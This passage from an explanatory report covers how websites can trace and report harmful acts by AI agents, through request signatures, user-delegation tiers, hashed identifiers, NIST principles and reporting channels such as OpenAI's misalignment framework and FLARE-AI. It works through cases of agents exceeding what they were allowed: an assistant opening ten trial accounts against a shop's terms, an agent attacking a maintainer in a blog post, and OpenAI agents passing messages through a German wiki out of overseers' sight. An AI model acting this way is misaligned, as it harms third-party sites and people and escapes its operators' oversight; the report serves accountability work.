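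There is a case for omitting a shared blacklist, since it would need rules about evidence and appeals, and a site could use a false accusation to harm a competitor's agent. Without one, a report can protect others besides the site that wrote it only if it reaches the agent operator or someone else with influence over the agent.

### Status and adoption

Cloudflare announced Web Bot Auth in May 2025, and the IETF approved the working group's charter on 23 October 2025. The charter set April 2026 as the date for sending the authentication standard to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, but the working group missed that date. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* notes that the working group adopted its first document only in September 2026. On 1 September, the status page for Meunier and Major's draft listed it as a working-group document that had not yet gone to the steering group. The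 draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless the working group replaces it with a newer one.

Some central rules are recent. Earlier versions did not require every signed request to carry a Signature-Agent header, and the URL became the identifier late in the drafting. Deployments still send an older format of the header. A site that built its checks from an early version may not follow the rule about URL and key pairs.

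Most of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues and Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria tested did not sign their requests, and Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria point out that agents that do sign can choose when to do so. Cloudflare's first signed agents in August 2025 were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. According to *web-bot-auth*, an online guide to the protocol, Google is experimenting with signatures for its own agent. There is no published figure for the share of agent visits that carry a valid signature.

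Even less is known about how many sites use signature verification. Cloudflare verifies signatures for its customers, and Akamai does the same at the edge of its network, then lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent. The guide also lists Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel. None of these sources gives the number of sites that act on the results. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7 per cent of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. Those sites could get verification from Cloudflare, but the share that uses it may be far smaller. When Lee announced the signed-agent category, the planned control for acting on these agents as a group was for Cloudflare's Enterprise customers.

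Sites have some reason to leave signature verification to a network company. A site that does it itself must fetch a file from an address chosen by a stranger. The stranger could point it to an enormous file or to a machine inside the site's own network, so the site needs limits on size, time and destination. Some members of the steering group worried about a related burden when they voted on the charter. In the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025) ballot record, Paul Wouters asked why a web server should have to process information about bots, possibly malicious ones, when the bots could ask the server for permission.

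### The payment networks' versions

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay are both built on Web Bot Auth. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* explains how Cloudflare checks requests made under these schemes for merchants. An agent first registers with the payment network, which publishes the agent's key in its own directory. The agent must then tag each signed request as either browsing or paying and include a nonce. Cloudflare rejects any request whose nonce it has recently seen.

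The compulsory nonce makes a merchant's log better evidence than the basic protocol guarantees, because copies of a request do not get through. Registration also helps, since the payment network knows which agents it has admitted and can link them to cardholders. But the signature on the sample browsing request in Lohe and Allen's article covers only the merchant's name and the path, not the method or body. The request also lacks the Signature-Agent header that the September 2026 draft requires, so at least that example no longer fits the standard. Cloudflare intends to keep the schemes in line with Web Bot Auth.

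These schemes would only partly help the ticket site. They could show that a registered assistant made the ten purchases. But they cover only shopping agents, and a maintainer whom an agent attacks in a blog post, or a small site that an agent overloads, has no payment to trace.

### The gatekeeper objection

A signature shows only that the same party has returned, so a site still needs a reason to trust that party. Many sites will rely on a list. Cloudflare maintains a public directory of verified bots and signed agents, and its customers can write rules that treat the listed agents differently. To be listed, an agent's maker must apply through a form and comply with Cloudflare's policy.

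Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that this makes Cloudflare the arbiter of which agents may use much of the web. It accepts that the signature standard is sound but criticises the programme around it. By its account, applicants must also reach a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare removes inactive entries. A new or specialised agent may therefore sign every request correctly and still lack the status that sites look for. Cloudflare sells the controls that use the list, so it has a commercial reason to make the list matter. Agent Community wants a neutral directory that no single verifier controls.

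Nobody needs Cloudflare's permission to sign or verify requests. An agent can publish a key on its own domain, and any site can fetch that key and set its own policy. Akamai and others already run competing services. A companion draft describes lists of agents' addresses and a signature agent card in which each agent gives its name and contacts. The WebBotAuthN Working Group's *DRAFT Charter* said the design should create no new "choke points" around the identity of bots. The approved charter is weaker and calls for the group to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

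This answers the objection to the protocol better than the objection to how people will use it. A small site that cannot run its own checks will probably accept its network company's list, and an agent that depends on thousands of such sites will need to be on that list. Competing lists would reduce Cloudflare's power, but an agent might then have to satisfy several companies.

For third-party reports, though, a curated list has an advantage over an open protocol. The ticket site can block assistant.example only on its own pages, and the protocol gives it no way to warn others. A company that keeps a widely used list could hear complaints from many sites and remove an agent from all their lists of trusted visitors at once. That power worries Agent Community, but it could also make an agent operator take a small site's complaint seriously, provided that the company listens to small sites and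 treats the accused agent fairly.

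## Tracing an act past the agent operator to the customer or the developer

The ticket site can usually trace a signature on the ten sign-ups only to assistant.example, the company that runs the assistant. The signature doesn't identify the customer who asked for ten cheap seats or the developer who trained the model that chose to get them through trial accounts.

The ticket site can use the names of both the customer and the developer. If the operator can tell which customer was involved, it can warn that person or close the account without cutting off other customers. But the customer never mentioned trial accounts, and the next one who asks for cheap seats may get them the same way. The operator can make this less likely by telling the assistant to respect one-per-person offers, or by stopping it from opening accounts at all. Those measures cover only the operator's own product, but other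 companies' assistants may run on the same model, which only the developer can retrain. If 20 companies with equal numbers of customers had built shopping assistants on the model, a correction by one company would fix 5 per cent of the problem, while the developer could fix all of it once the companies had moved to a new version.

### Who holds which records

The ticket site's records show that somebody submitted a form at 10:00 and what it contained. The operator's records can connect that request to a customer's session and show which model the assistant used. A developer that hosts its own model sees only the assistant's calls to that model, often made through the operator's account rather than the customer's. A complaint about the model will therefore usually reach the developer only if the operator passes it on.

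The site can give the developer a more direct way to trace the act by quoting distinctive details, such as the ten email addresses. These probably passed through the model, so they should appear in the developer's records of the calls, if it keeps any. The developer could search for them, find the session and read the instructions that came with it. The operator may have told the assistant to get the lowest price by any available means, in which case the operator should change its instructions. If the assistant opens trial accounts without being told to do anything like that, the fault more likely lies in the model.

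If an agent signs in with the customer's password and one-time code and doesn't identify itself, the site's logs record only the customer, as Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) explains. The site can then complain only to the customer, who has little reason to pass the complaint on.

A name can also be too general. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a discussion at an IETF meeting about the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. For example, a signature from assistant.example covers every copy of the assistant, but the complaint is about the one that was shopping for a particular customer at 10:00. That copy may also have created a subagent to fill in the forms, so the site may have dealt with a program the customer never instructed.

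### The four tiers of Trusted Agent Delegation

On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity proposed Trusted Agent Delegation, a framework that would let sites tell apart the users of a single agent. Tools for Humanity develops World ID, a credential meant to prove that its holder is human. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) presents the framework as a response to intermediaries that hide users from the servers they visit.

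The proposal uses the example of Ezra, a human assistant who runs errands for four clients. According to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*, a store that has dealt only with Ezra cannot prove which client authorised a disputed purchase. A bank that catches one client guessing passwords can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. The framework defines four tiers of identification, and a site can require a higher tier when the risk is greater. The table applies the tiers to the bank.

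| Tier | What the bank learns about the client | What it can do about the password guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only that Ezra has come | Serve Ezra or ban her, along with all four clients |
| Session | Which requests belong to the same errand | End that errand and keep serving the other clients |
| Account | That this client also sent Ezra on earlier errands | Refuse this client whenever Ezra comes on their behalf |
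| Unique | An identifier that stays with the client everywhere | Refuse this client even if they hire another assistant |

At the session tier, the ticket site could connect the ten sign-ups if the assistant made them all in one session. At the account tier, it could connect them even if the assistant spread them over ten days, because each one would carry a stable identifier from the operator or a third party. The customer could still escape a block by opening a second account with the operator or switching to another assistant. The unique tier prevents this with a government ID or a credential such as World ID.

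When the identifiers come from the operator, the two middle tiers depend on the operator's honesty. An operator could make one customer look like many by issuing a new identifier on every visit. The framework partly addresses this through reputation, since a site can give more trust to an identifier with a good history and watch for users who keep changing theirs. This puts genuine newcomers at a disadvantage because they look the same as banned customers with new identifiers. Under the framework, operators should also act when sites report abusive users.

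The unique tier has limited reach. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity said that World ID had more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person. Help Net Security puts the weekly users of OpenAI's Instant Checkout at roughly 900 million, so a shop that accepted only World ID would turn most of them away. Government IDs are more common, but in a survey of 4,050 European consumers by the identity company Signicat, only 15 per cent would trust AI to use their digital identity. Tools for Humanity also benefits if sites ask for the top tier, because it supplies one of the credentials.

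All four tiers concern the user, so a site could know which customer sent an agent without knowing whose model it ran on.

### Hashed user identifiers

An operator can give a site a stable identifier for a customer without giving the customer's name. The usual tool is a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same short string. The string alone does not reveal the text. A hashed email address is still weak protection, because anyone can hash a suspected address and compare the results, and a computer can test millions of addresses this way in seconds. A careful operator therefore adds a secret that only it knows before hashing the address.

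Suppose the ticket customer has account number 4821 with the assistant's operator. The operator hashes its secret, the name tickets.example and the number 4821 together, and gets a string that begins with 7c1e. It sends that string with each of the ten sign-ups, so the ticket site can tell that one customer is behind them even though the email addresses all differ. The site can block the string and quote it in a complaint, and the operator can repeat the calculation for its customers until it finds the match. For the customer's bank, the operator uses the bank's name instead and gets a different string, so the bank and the ticket site cannot tell from the strings that they share a customer.

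Cloudflare's Account Abuse Protection, available to some customers in early access, flags logins and sign-ups made by personal agents and lets a site apply a firewall rule to one hashed user ID. The site can then act against one abusive user without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*).

A hashed identifier's usefulness depends on what is hashed. If it is the username or email address entered on the site's own form, ten addresses produce ten identifiers, and the ticket site can't tell from them that one customer is behind all ten. A password guesser who tries 500 usernames would likewise appear as 500 users, most of them victims. Such an identifier works against a single account that keeps misbehaving, but to catch one customer with many accounts, the site needs an identifier based on the customer's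 account with the operator, which only the operator can supply.

### Agent IDs and proof of delegation

Researchers had proposed more general versions of these identifiers before Cloudflare did. Chan and colleagues distinguish an agent ID, which identifies a particular instance of an agent and can carry information about it, from identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legal identity such as a person or a company. With an agent ID, the ticket site could tell that one instance made all ten sign-ups. Identity binding would give the site someone to hold responsible. If the ID also included the model the instance ran on, the site could send its complaint to the developer too.

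*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, proposes a signed credential that a user issues to an agent. The credential contains the agent's identity and properties, information about the user, and the permissions the user has granted, with limits on where they apply. A site that checks it can confirm that the visitor is an AI agent authorised by a specific person. In the ticket case, a credential that allowed purchases but not new accounts would have let the site refuse the first sign-up, so there would have been nothing to report.

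A site operator that knows which account was used often can't tell who gave the order. Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes a hypothetical traveller, Sarah, whose household assistant spends 120,000 of her airline miles overnight without her approval. Her husband may have asked the assistant about flights, or an intruder may have taken over the account. The airline can tell from its own records that somebody redeemed the miles, but not who. Indicio, which sells digital credentials, proposes to tie each agent to a credential from a government, bank or airline, so that the airline can check who is behind the request.

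The operator could look up what Sarah or her husband had said to the assistant. But *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), a proposal submitted to the IETF, objects that the operator's account of what a user authorised is then the only record, and nobody else can verify it. An operator facing a complaint has an interest in what that record shows. A later version, *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), has the user sign an authorisation before the agent starts. The signed receipt states what the agent may do and for how long, and includes a hash of the operator's instructions and a commitment to the state of the model. It is stored in a log that allows additions but no changes.

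A receipt like this would be evidence about the conduct of all three parties. In the earlier case of the bank customer whose assistant moved savings to cover a purchase, it could show whether the customer had allowed transfers. It would help less in the ticket case, because "as cheaply as you can" neither permits nor forbids trial accounts, and the customer's signature would not make the request clearer. Nelson's draft is also one person's proposal and has no official status as a standard.

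Governments have little of this in place. In Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, a World Bank specialist rates existing systems as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but only partly able to establish whom an agent acts for. She rates them as weak at proving that someone may represent a company, and says a way to check that a particular action falls within an agent's authority is still "to be built".

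### What NIST has produced

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a project on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST received more than 600 responses and has since published a summary of them, as well as a post about bad habits, such as letting an agent use one's own password. On 27 October it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

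According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST's principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. They also call for a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards do not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide.

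The ticket site cannot use any of this to look up an agent. The principles would help more once a complaint reaches the operator, because an operator that followed them would have a trustworthy record of what its assistant did and for whom. But that record goes back only as far as whoever launched the agent, and a complaint about the model has to reach the developer.

### Accountability and privacy

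The identifiers used to trace agents also make it easier to monitor their customers. Flanagan's examples include people who use an agent to manage a medical condition, look for affordable housing or find a new contract without telling their current clients. An agent's requests can reveal more than browsing history does, because they may include what the person wanted, the limits they set and the decisions they were willing to delegate. If many sites received the same identifier, they or a data broker could combine the requests into a profile of the customer.

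Sites would have commercial reasons to use a customer's identifier for more than dealing with abuse. The principle behind Trusted Agent Delegation is that sites should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user who comes through an agent. Recognizing and serving users are business purposes, and an identifier introduced to deal with abuse could just as easily support targeted advertising or higher prices for customers who seem willing to pay them. Central registers create a related risk. Indicio points out that a company that checks every agent against its own list would see every booking the agents make.

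Third-party reports usually need much less than a universal identifier. The ticket site needs to recognise a returning customer and give the operator a reference that leads to the right account. It can do both without the customer's name, using a hashed identifier that is different for each site. If ten sites complain about ten different identifiers, the operator can still discover that they belong to one customer. The operator already knows what that customer asked its assistant to do, so it learns little new about them from the complaints. Some goals need no user identifier. MOLE, a protocol that the proposal mentions, aims to limit request rates without one.

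This arrangement depends on the operator acting on complaints. If the operator ignores them, each site can block its own identifier for the customer but cannot warn the others. A customer who switches operators also starts with a clean record at every site. A universal identifier would address both problems, but it would also make mistakes more damaging. A person wrongly accused by one site could lose access to many others and have no second identity to use. Such mistakes are likely because detectors sometimes mistake people for agents, and a valid session does not show who gave the order.

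The case for a universal identifier is therefore strongest where a single act can do serious harm and the site would ask a human visitor for identification anyway, as a bank does when it opens an account. The case is weak where the harm is small, such as a site's loss of nine discounts. Indicio's proposal tries to limit the loss of privacy by giving an agent a separate, unlinkable connection to each business and disclosing only the data a task needs. This would help Sarah more with a forum or a shop than with airlines, which need her legal name to let her board and could match her by it.

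### Agents that nobody can trace

Most of these proposals assume that a company stands between the customer and the site. Rijo notes that Trusted Agent Delegation mainly covers agents hosted off the user's device and treats local agents such as OpenClaw separately. People can install and run OpenClaw themselves, so there may be no agent operator to sign its requests or answer a complaint.

Whether anyone else can trace such an agent depends on its model. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and charge for access. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) are public. The table shows which outside companies could have useful records in four common arrangements.

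| Where the agent runs | Where the model runs | Who can connect an act to the customer | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's cloud | Developer's servers | Operator | Calls from the operator's account |
| Operator's cloud | Operator's servers, from open weights | Operator | Nothing |
| Customer's computer, without an operator | Developer's servers | Developer, through the account that pays for the calls | Calls from the customer's account |
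| Customer's computer, without an operator | The same computer, from open weights | No company | Nothing |

The third arrangement is easier to trace than it first appears, because an OpenClaw agent that runs on a hosted model calls the model through an account, which the developer can suspend. The site will have difficulty working out which developer to ask, since the request comes from a home internet address and has no signature. It could send the same complaint to several developers and ask each to search for the ten email addresses, if they accept such requests.

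In the last arrangement, no company sees both the customer and the agent's work. The developer can train a better-behaved version, but it cannot alter copies that people have already downloaded, and users can modify their own copies. The ticket site may still find the buyer through the payment card or the name on the booking, or it might persuade a court to order the internet provider to name the subscriber behind the IP address. A maintainer whom an agent attacks in a blog post has no payment to trace, and whoever ran the agent in the earlier case of this kind stayed anonymous.

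Sites could identify local agents if the agents' owners cooperated. 1Password, which sells a password manager, argues that an agent on a user's machine cannot vouch for itself, so trust must rest on something separate. It suggests installing a trusted application on the same machine, with a key kept in secure hardware where the agent cannot copy it. A site could then recognise the device on each visit. But people would have to install the application, and someone planning to open ten trial accounts would have good reason not to, since the site could link the accounts to one device.

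NIST also expects local agents to remain in use. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST warned in August that an agent with its user's full permissions can easily pass for that user, and that organisations then struggle to keep a central record of which agent did what. NIST recommends confining such agents to a restricted environment, which limits what they can reach but does not help an outsider identify whose agent it was.

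## Where a report can be sent and what happens to it

Once the ticket site traces the ten sign-ups to assistant.example, it has to find someone there who will read a complaint. Large AI companies run several reporting channels, but they built most of them for their users and for security researchers. A site that knows the agent only from its own traffic is in neither group.

### The companies' own channels

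OpenAI has a web form for reporting content. Its help page lists what people can report: ChatGPT conversations and responses, shared links, GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT), advertisements and posts in OpenAI's forums. All of these are on OpenAI's own platforms, and the page has no category for what an agent did on someone else's site. The ticket site's operator couldn't link to the customer's conversation anyway, having never seen it. The page includes no promise of a reply.

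Other companies' channels are no better suited to the ticket case. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, four of which belong to developers.

| Channel | Scope | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content form | Safety incidents in OpenAI's systems | 6 to 9 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | No |
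| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 | Yes |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities in Google's systems | 8 or 9 | No |

A vulnerability programme would suit a site that had found a way to hijack the assistant with hidden text. In the ticket case, the assistant broke a shop's terms while doing its job, and no attacker or security hole was involved. These programmes usually tell reporters whether a submission is in scope, so the ticket site might at least receive a rejection.

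The survey includes no channel at Meta or at a company that only operates agents. Meta runs a bug bounty, which pays people who find security flaws, but it has no known published category for Muse's conduct on another company's site. Smaller agent operators may offer only customer support.

Outsiders may not find the reporting channels that do exist. Many of the AI flaw researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know about the reporting options, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The support staff of a ticket shop are unlikely to know about them either. They could try two older internet conventions, though neither requires the company to answer. One reserves the mailbox name "abuse" at any domain for complaints about bad behaviour, and the other is security.txt, a file at a fixed location in which a company gives its security contact.

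### The signature agent card

An agent that signs its requests can also publish a contact for complaints. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes putting this contact in a file called the signature agent card. A site can find the card through the Signature-Agent URL or a registry, which is a list of links to cards. The table shows the fields that matter most for a complaint.

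| Field | What it contains | How the ticket site could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | One or more addresses, typically for email | To send the report |
| Purpose | The intended use of the data that the agent collects | To check a crawler's conduct against its stated aim; of little use for a purchase |
| Trigger | Whether a user started the request or the agent scans on its own | To learn that a customer is probably behind the visit |
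| Rate control | How a site can slow the agent down, for example with error code 429 ("too many requests") | To try a remedy before it writes to anyone |
| Rate expectation | The expected traffic, for example 10 requests a second on average and 100 at most | To compare its logs with the operator's own figure |

The rate fields would help a small site that an agent has overloaded. If the card gives a maximum of 100 requests a second and the log shows 400, the site can report that the agent exceeded its operator's own limit, without arguing about what rate is reasonable. The rate fields would not help the ticket site, because ten sign-ups in an hour would average less than 0.1 requests a second even if each took 30 requests. The purpose field is also designed for crawlers. The sample card gives "tdm" (text and data mining), and no field lets an operator promise to respect a shop's terms.

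Every field is optional, but a card must contain at least one, so a card with a name and no contact is valid. The draft does not yet specify a format for either rate field. It describes the contacts as reliable communication channels but sets no deadline for a reply and no duty to read the messages. Such a duty would have to come from a contract, a law or the rules of a registry that admits the agent.

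A contact can also be false. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious actors may list properties that are not theirs. The ticket scalper could put a rival's email address on its card, and every site it abused would complain to the rival. A signature would show who published the card, but the scalper can validly sign a card with false contents. A careful site would therefore check that the contact's domain matches the Signature-Agent URL, or ask the recipient to confirm that the agent is theirs.

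A registry can announce that it has removed an agent, but the draft's proposed message contains only the word "delete" and the agent's address. Other sites would learn about the removal but not the complaint that led to it. The May 2026 version of the draft expires on 27 November 2026.

### What a usable report contains

If the card for assistant.example lists an address, the ticket site's report should let the recipient find the session and understand what was wrong with it without having to trust the site on either point.

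| Part of the report | Content in the ticket case |
|---|---|
| Who | The Signature-Agent URL and the customer's hashed identifier, 7c1e… |
| When | The date and the ten sign-up times, to the second and with the time zone |
| What | Ten trial accounts, ten discounted purchases, and the order numbers |
| Evidence | The three signature headers for each sign-up, the parts of the request they cover, and the saved key directory |
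| Rule | The one-trial-per-person clause, in the version in force that day |
| Harm | Nine discounts that the site did not intend to give, with their value |
| Unknown | Whether the customer asked for the accounts, and which model the assistant used |
| Steps taken | The site has closed the accounts and blocked the identifier |
| Request | Find the cause, prevent a repeat, keep the records and reply to a named person |

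The entry for unknowns protects the site. If the site accuses the customer of fraud but the assistant opened the accounts on its own initiative, the operator has a reason to dismiss the whole report. The site also has to decide how much personal data to send. The operator can probably find the session from the identifier and the times, so the site can leave out the ten email addresses until someone asks for them or until it writes to the developer, who may have no other way to search.

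Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model and its version, how the user accessed it, and where, since laws differ by location. The ticket site has no access to any of this, so the operator has to add it before passing the complaint to the developer.

A counterparty without server logs can still file a useful report. The volunteer maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post could provide a link to the post, a saved copy, the name of the account that submitted the rejected code, and the times of the post and the submission. But he had no company to send them to.

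### How a company would match, assess and act on it

After checking the signatures, the operator searches its records for visits to tickets.example at the reported times. Suppose the assistant submits one sign-up form a minute to that site across all its customers, and the two companies' clocks may differ by up to 30 seconds in either direction. Each reported time would then match, on average, one unrelated sign-up as well as the right one, so a single time would not be enough to identify the session. But an unrelated session is very unlikely to match all ten times. The hashed identifier gives the operator a separate check.

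If the assistant had not signed its requests, the operator could search for the order numbers or the ten email addresses. This works only if the operator keeps the content of its sessions, or at least the forms the assistant submitted.

The session should then show whether the idea of using trial accounts came from the customer, the operator's instructions or the model. If it came from the model, the operator can forbid repeat sign-ups for now and send the case to the developer.

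Before it closes the case, the operator should search for other sessions in which the assistant opened several accounts at one site. The ticket site saw only the ten accounts opened there, but the operator can see what the assistant did at every site. A single report is most useful for this search because it tells the operator what to look for.

Operators and developers can already refer to the same event by using shared identifiers. OpenAI sends safety alerts to companies that build on its models. Each alert leads to identifiers for a request and its response, which OpenAI says the company can use to find the affected work in its own records. An operator could quote the same identifiers when it forwards a complaint. OpenAI cautions its customers that an alert marked as a paused request does not confirm that the agent stopped or that anyone reversed its earlier actions. The same caution applies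 to a site told that its complaint is "resolved", because the operator may have corrected the assistant without reversing the ten purchases.

A good reply would tell the ticket site whether the operator found the session, what caused the conduct and what has changed. The operator can do this without disclosing the customer's conversation. But the site can't inspect the session to check the reply, so an operator that finds an embarrassing cause could answer that it found no matching session.

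### OpenAI's reporting framework

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a German wiki to communicate with each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company called it "past time" to define standards for sharing such events. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on conduct it had observed in the previous six months.

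Any OpenAI employee may flag a possible case. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no timetable for complex cases, which include those where it may have to notify a third party. The intrusion into Hugging Face would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

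The cases most likely to concern a site operator are therefore the ones without a deadline. This is partly justified, because OpenAI may need the other company's logs to establish what happened, and early publication could expose a weakness the victim hasn't fixed yet. But OpenAI could have set a deadline for telling the victim privately and left the publication date open.

OpenAI also uses the framework to publish what it finds, but the framework does little to bring in complaints. OpenAI discovered the conduct in all six reports during training or evaluation, according to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). Press accounts describe how employees flag cases but mention no equivalent for outsiders, so an employee would probably have to take up a complaint from the ticket site. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told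 NPR that the process was a step in the right direction but "remains internal and voluntary".

The ticket case might not count as misalignment at all. Gulf News gives OpenAI's definition as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. An assistant that bought ten cheap seats followed its instructions, so it was misaligned only if its developer also intended it to respect the terms of the sites it uses. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that OpenAI said it was prioritising its review of past agent activity by the type and severity of the impact on third parties. A complaint about nine lost discounts would therefore get low priority.

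Each published report is meant to explain how OpenAI discovered the conduct, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. If OpenAI does so, readers will eventually be able to count how many cases began with an outsider's report. OpenAI also plans to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

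### Independent channels

A site that can't tell whose model was involved needs a reporting channel that does not belong to one company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced one, FLARE-AI, on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Anyone can use this open-source tool to describe a flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system and prepare one report for several recipients.

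The tool begins with a few questions to sort the case, including whether real harm occurred and whether a malicious actor was involved, according to DCOD's *Signalement des failles d'IA* (2026). The ticket site would answer yes on harm and no on a malicious actor. Another question covers child sexual abuse material, which the tool does not accept; it refers anyone reporting such material to the authorities. The site would then complete six required fields and as many optional ones as it could, up to about 30 in all. At the end, the tool suggests developers, security bodies and incident databases that should receive the report, and produces a file their software can read.

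This could save a reporter a lot of work, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw separately to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. But at its release, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them. To reach any other organisation, the ticket site would have to download the file and send it on, so it would still need to find an address.

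DCOD notes that FLARE-AI keeps no reports on central servers. This protects any confidential details in a site's report, but it also means the tool can't detect when 100 shops report the same trick. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* compares it to Downdetector, a website that gathers users' reports of service outages, and describes specialists who verify each case. Gathering reports this way and verifying them would both require stored reports, which recipients would have to keep.

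The 49 experts consulted on the design came from developers, safety organisations, security bodies, incident databases, universities, bug bounty platforms and policy or standards groups. Hugging Face took part as a developer, and no group represented online shops, banks or other site operators. This may explain why the reports focus on the model and its version, which a researcher usually knows but a ticket site does not.

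FLARE-AI grew out of an earlier proposal, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), which called for a standard report, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, bounties for flaws and a Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to every company affected. The ticket site only read its own logs, so it needs legal protection less than a researcher who deliberately provoked a system does. The centre would help the site more, because it could pass the complaint to several developers at once and its staff would know whom to ask.

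A site with a small loss also has reason to want its report counted with others. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining individuals' reports to evaluate AI systems after their release. Nine discounts at one shop would not justify an investigation, but the same complaint from 100 shops might.

Public databases already collect reports, mainly to keep a record of them. The AI Incident Database takes submissions through a form and reviews them, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. A newer register, ai-incidents.eu, is run by a private company in Düsseldorf and has a confidential form. It opened with 25,824 records from seven collections, and some of the records describe the same event. Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* reports that the register distinguishes between accounts from providers, affected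 people and independent investigators, and shows whether anyone has fixed the problem.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices in designing a reporting system, including who may report, who receives the report and what happens afterwards. Incident databases are open to almost anyone, but they cannot make an agent's operator act. A report to one could still embarrass the operator into acting, and it keeps a record of a case the operator has ignored.

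### Public authorities

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and members of the public to report the most serious events, called "critical safety incidents". A report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

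Few complaints about agents would qualify. The law covers deaths or injuries caused by loss of control over a model, or by theft of or tampering with its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It does not cover trial abuse, an overloaded server or a defamatory blog post. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki incident either. When an event does qualify, the office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review reports from the public.

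A bill in the US Congress would have NIST write standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database, according to El Destape. That might make reports easier to compare, but a database alone would not require an operator to respond.

The European Union has several complaint routes, each for a particular kind of wrong. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that a company has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The complainant does not have to be a customer or a victim. But breaking a shop's terms is not in itself an infringement of the Act, and the authority does not have to decide the individual case. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but a shopping assistant would not ordinarily be a high-risk system. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose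 models sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category.

The volunteer maintainer would have better options if EU law applied. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, he could complain to a data protection authority about the use of his personal data, and he could go to court if the authority told him nothing about the complaint's progress within three months. Under the Digital Services Act, he could notify the company that hosted the post if he thought the post was illegal, and the company would have to consider the notice and tell him its decision. Few other routes give a reporter a right to an answer. But the host can only remove the post, and it may not know whose agent wrote it.

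### False, hostile and mass-produced reports

A channel that anyone can use will also receive bad reports, many of them honest mistakes. The shop's detector in the earlier example raised 3,970 alarms a day, 2,970 of them about people. If the shop reported every alarm and each report took five minutes to read, reading that one shop's reports would take about 330 hours a day. El Destape reports that specialists expect filtering out irrelevant reports to be a significant challenge for FLARE-AI.

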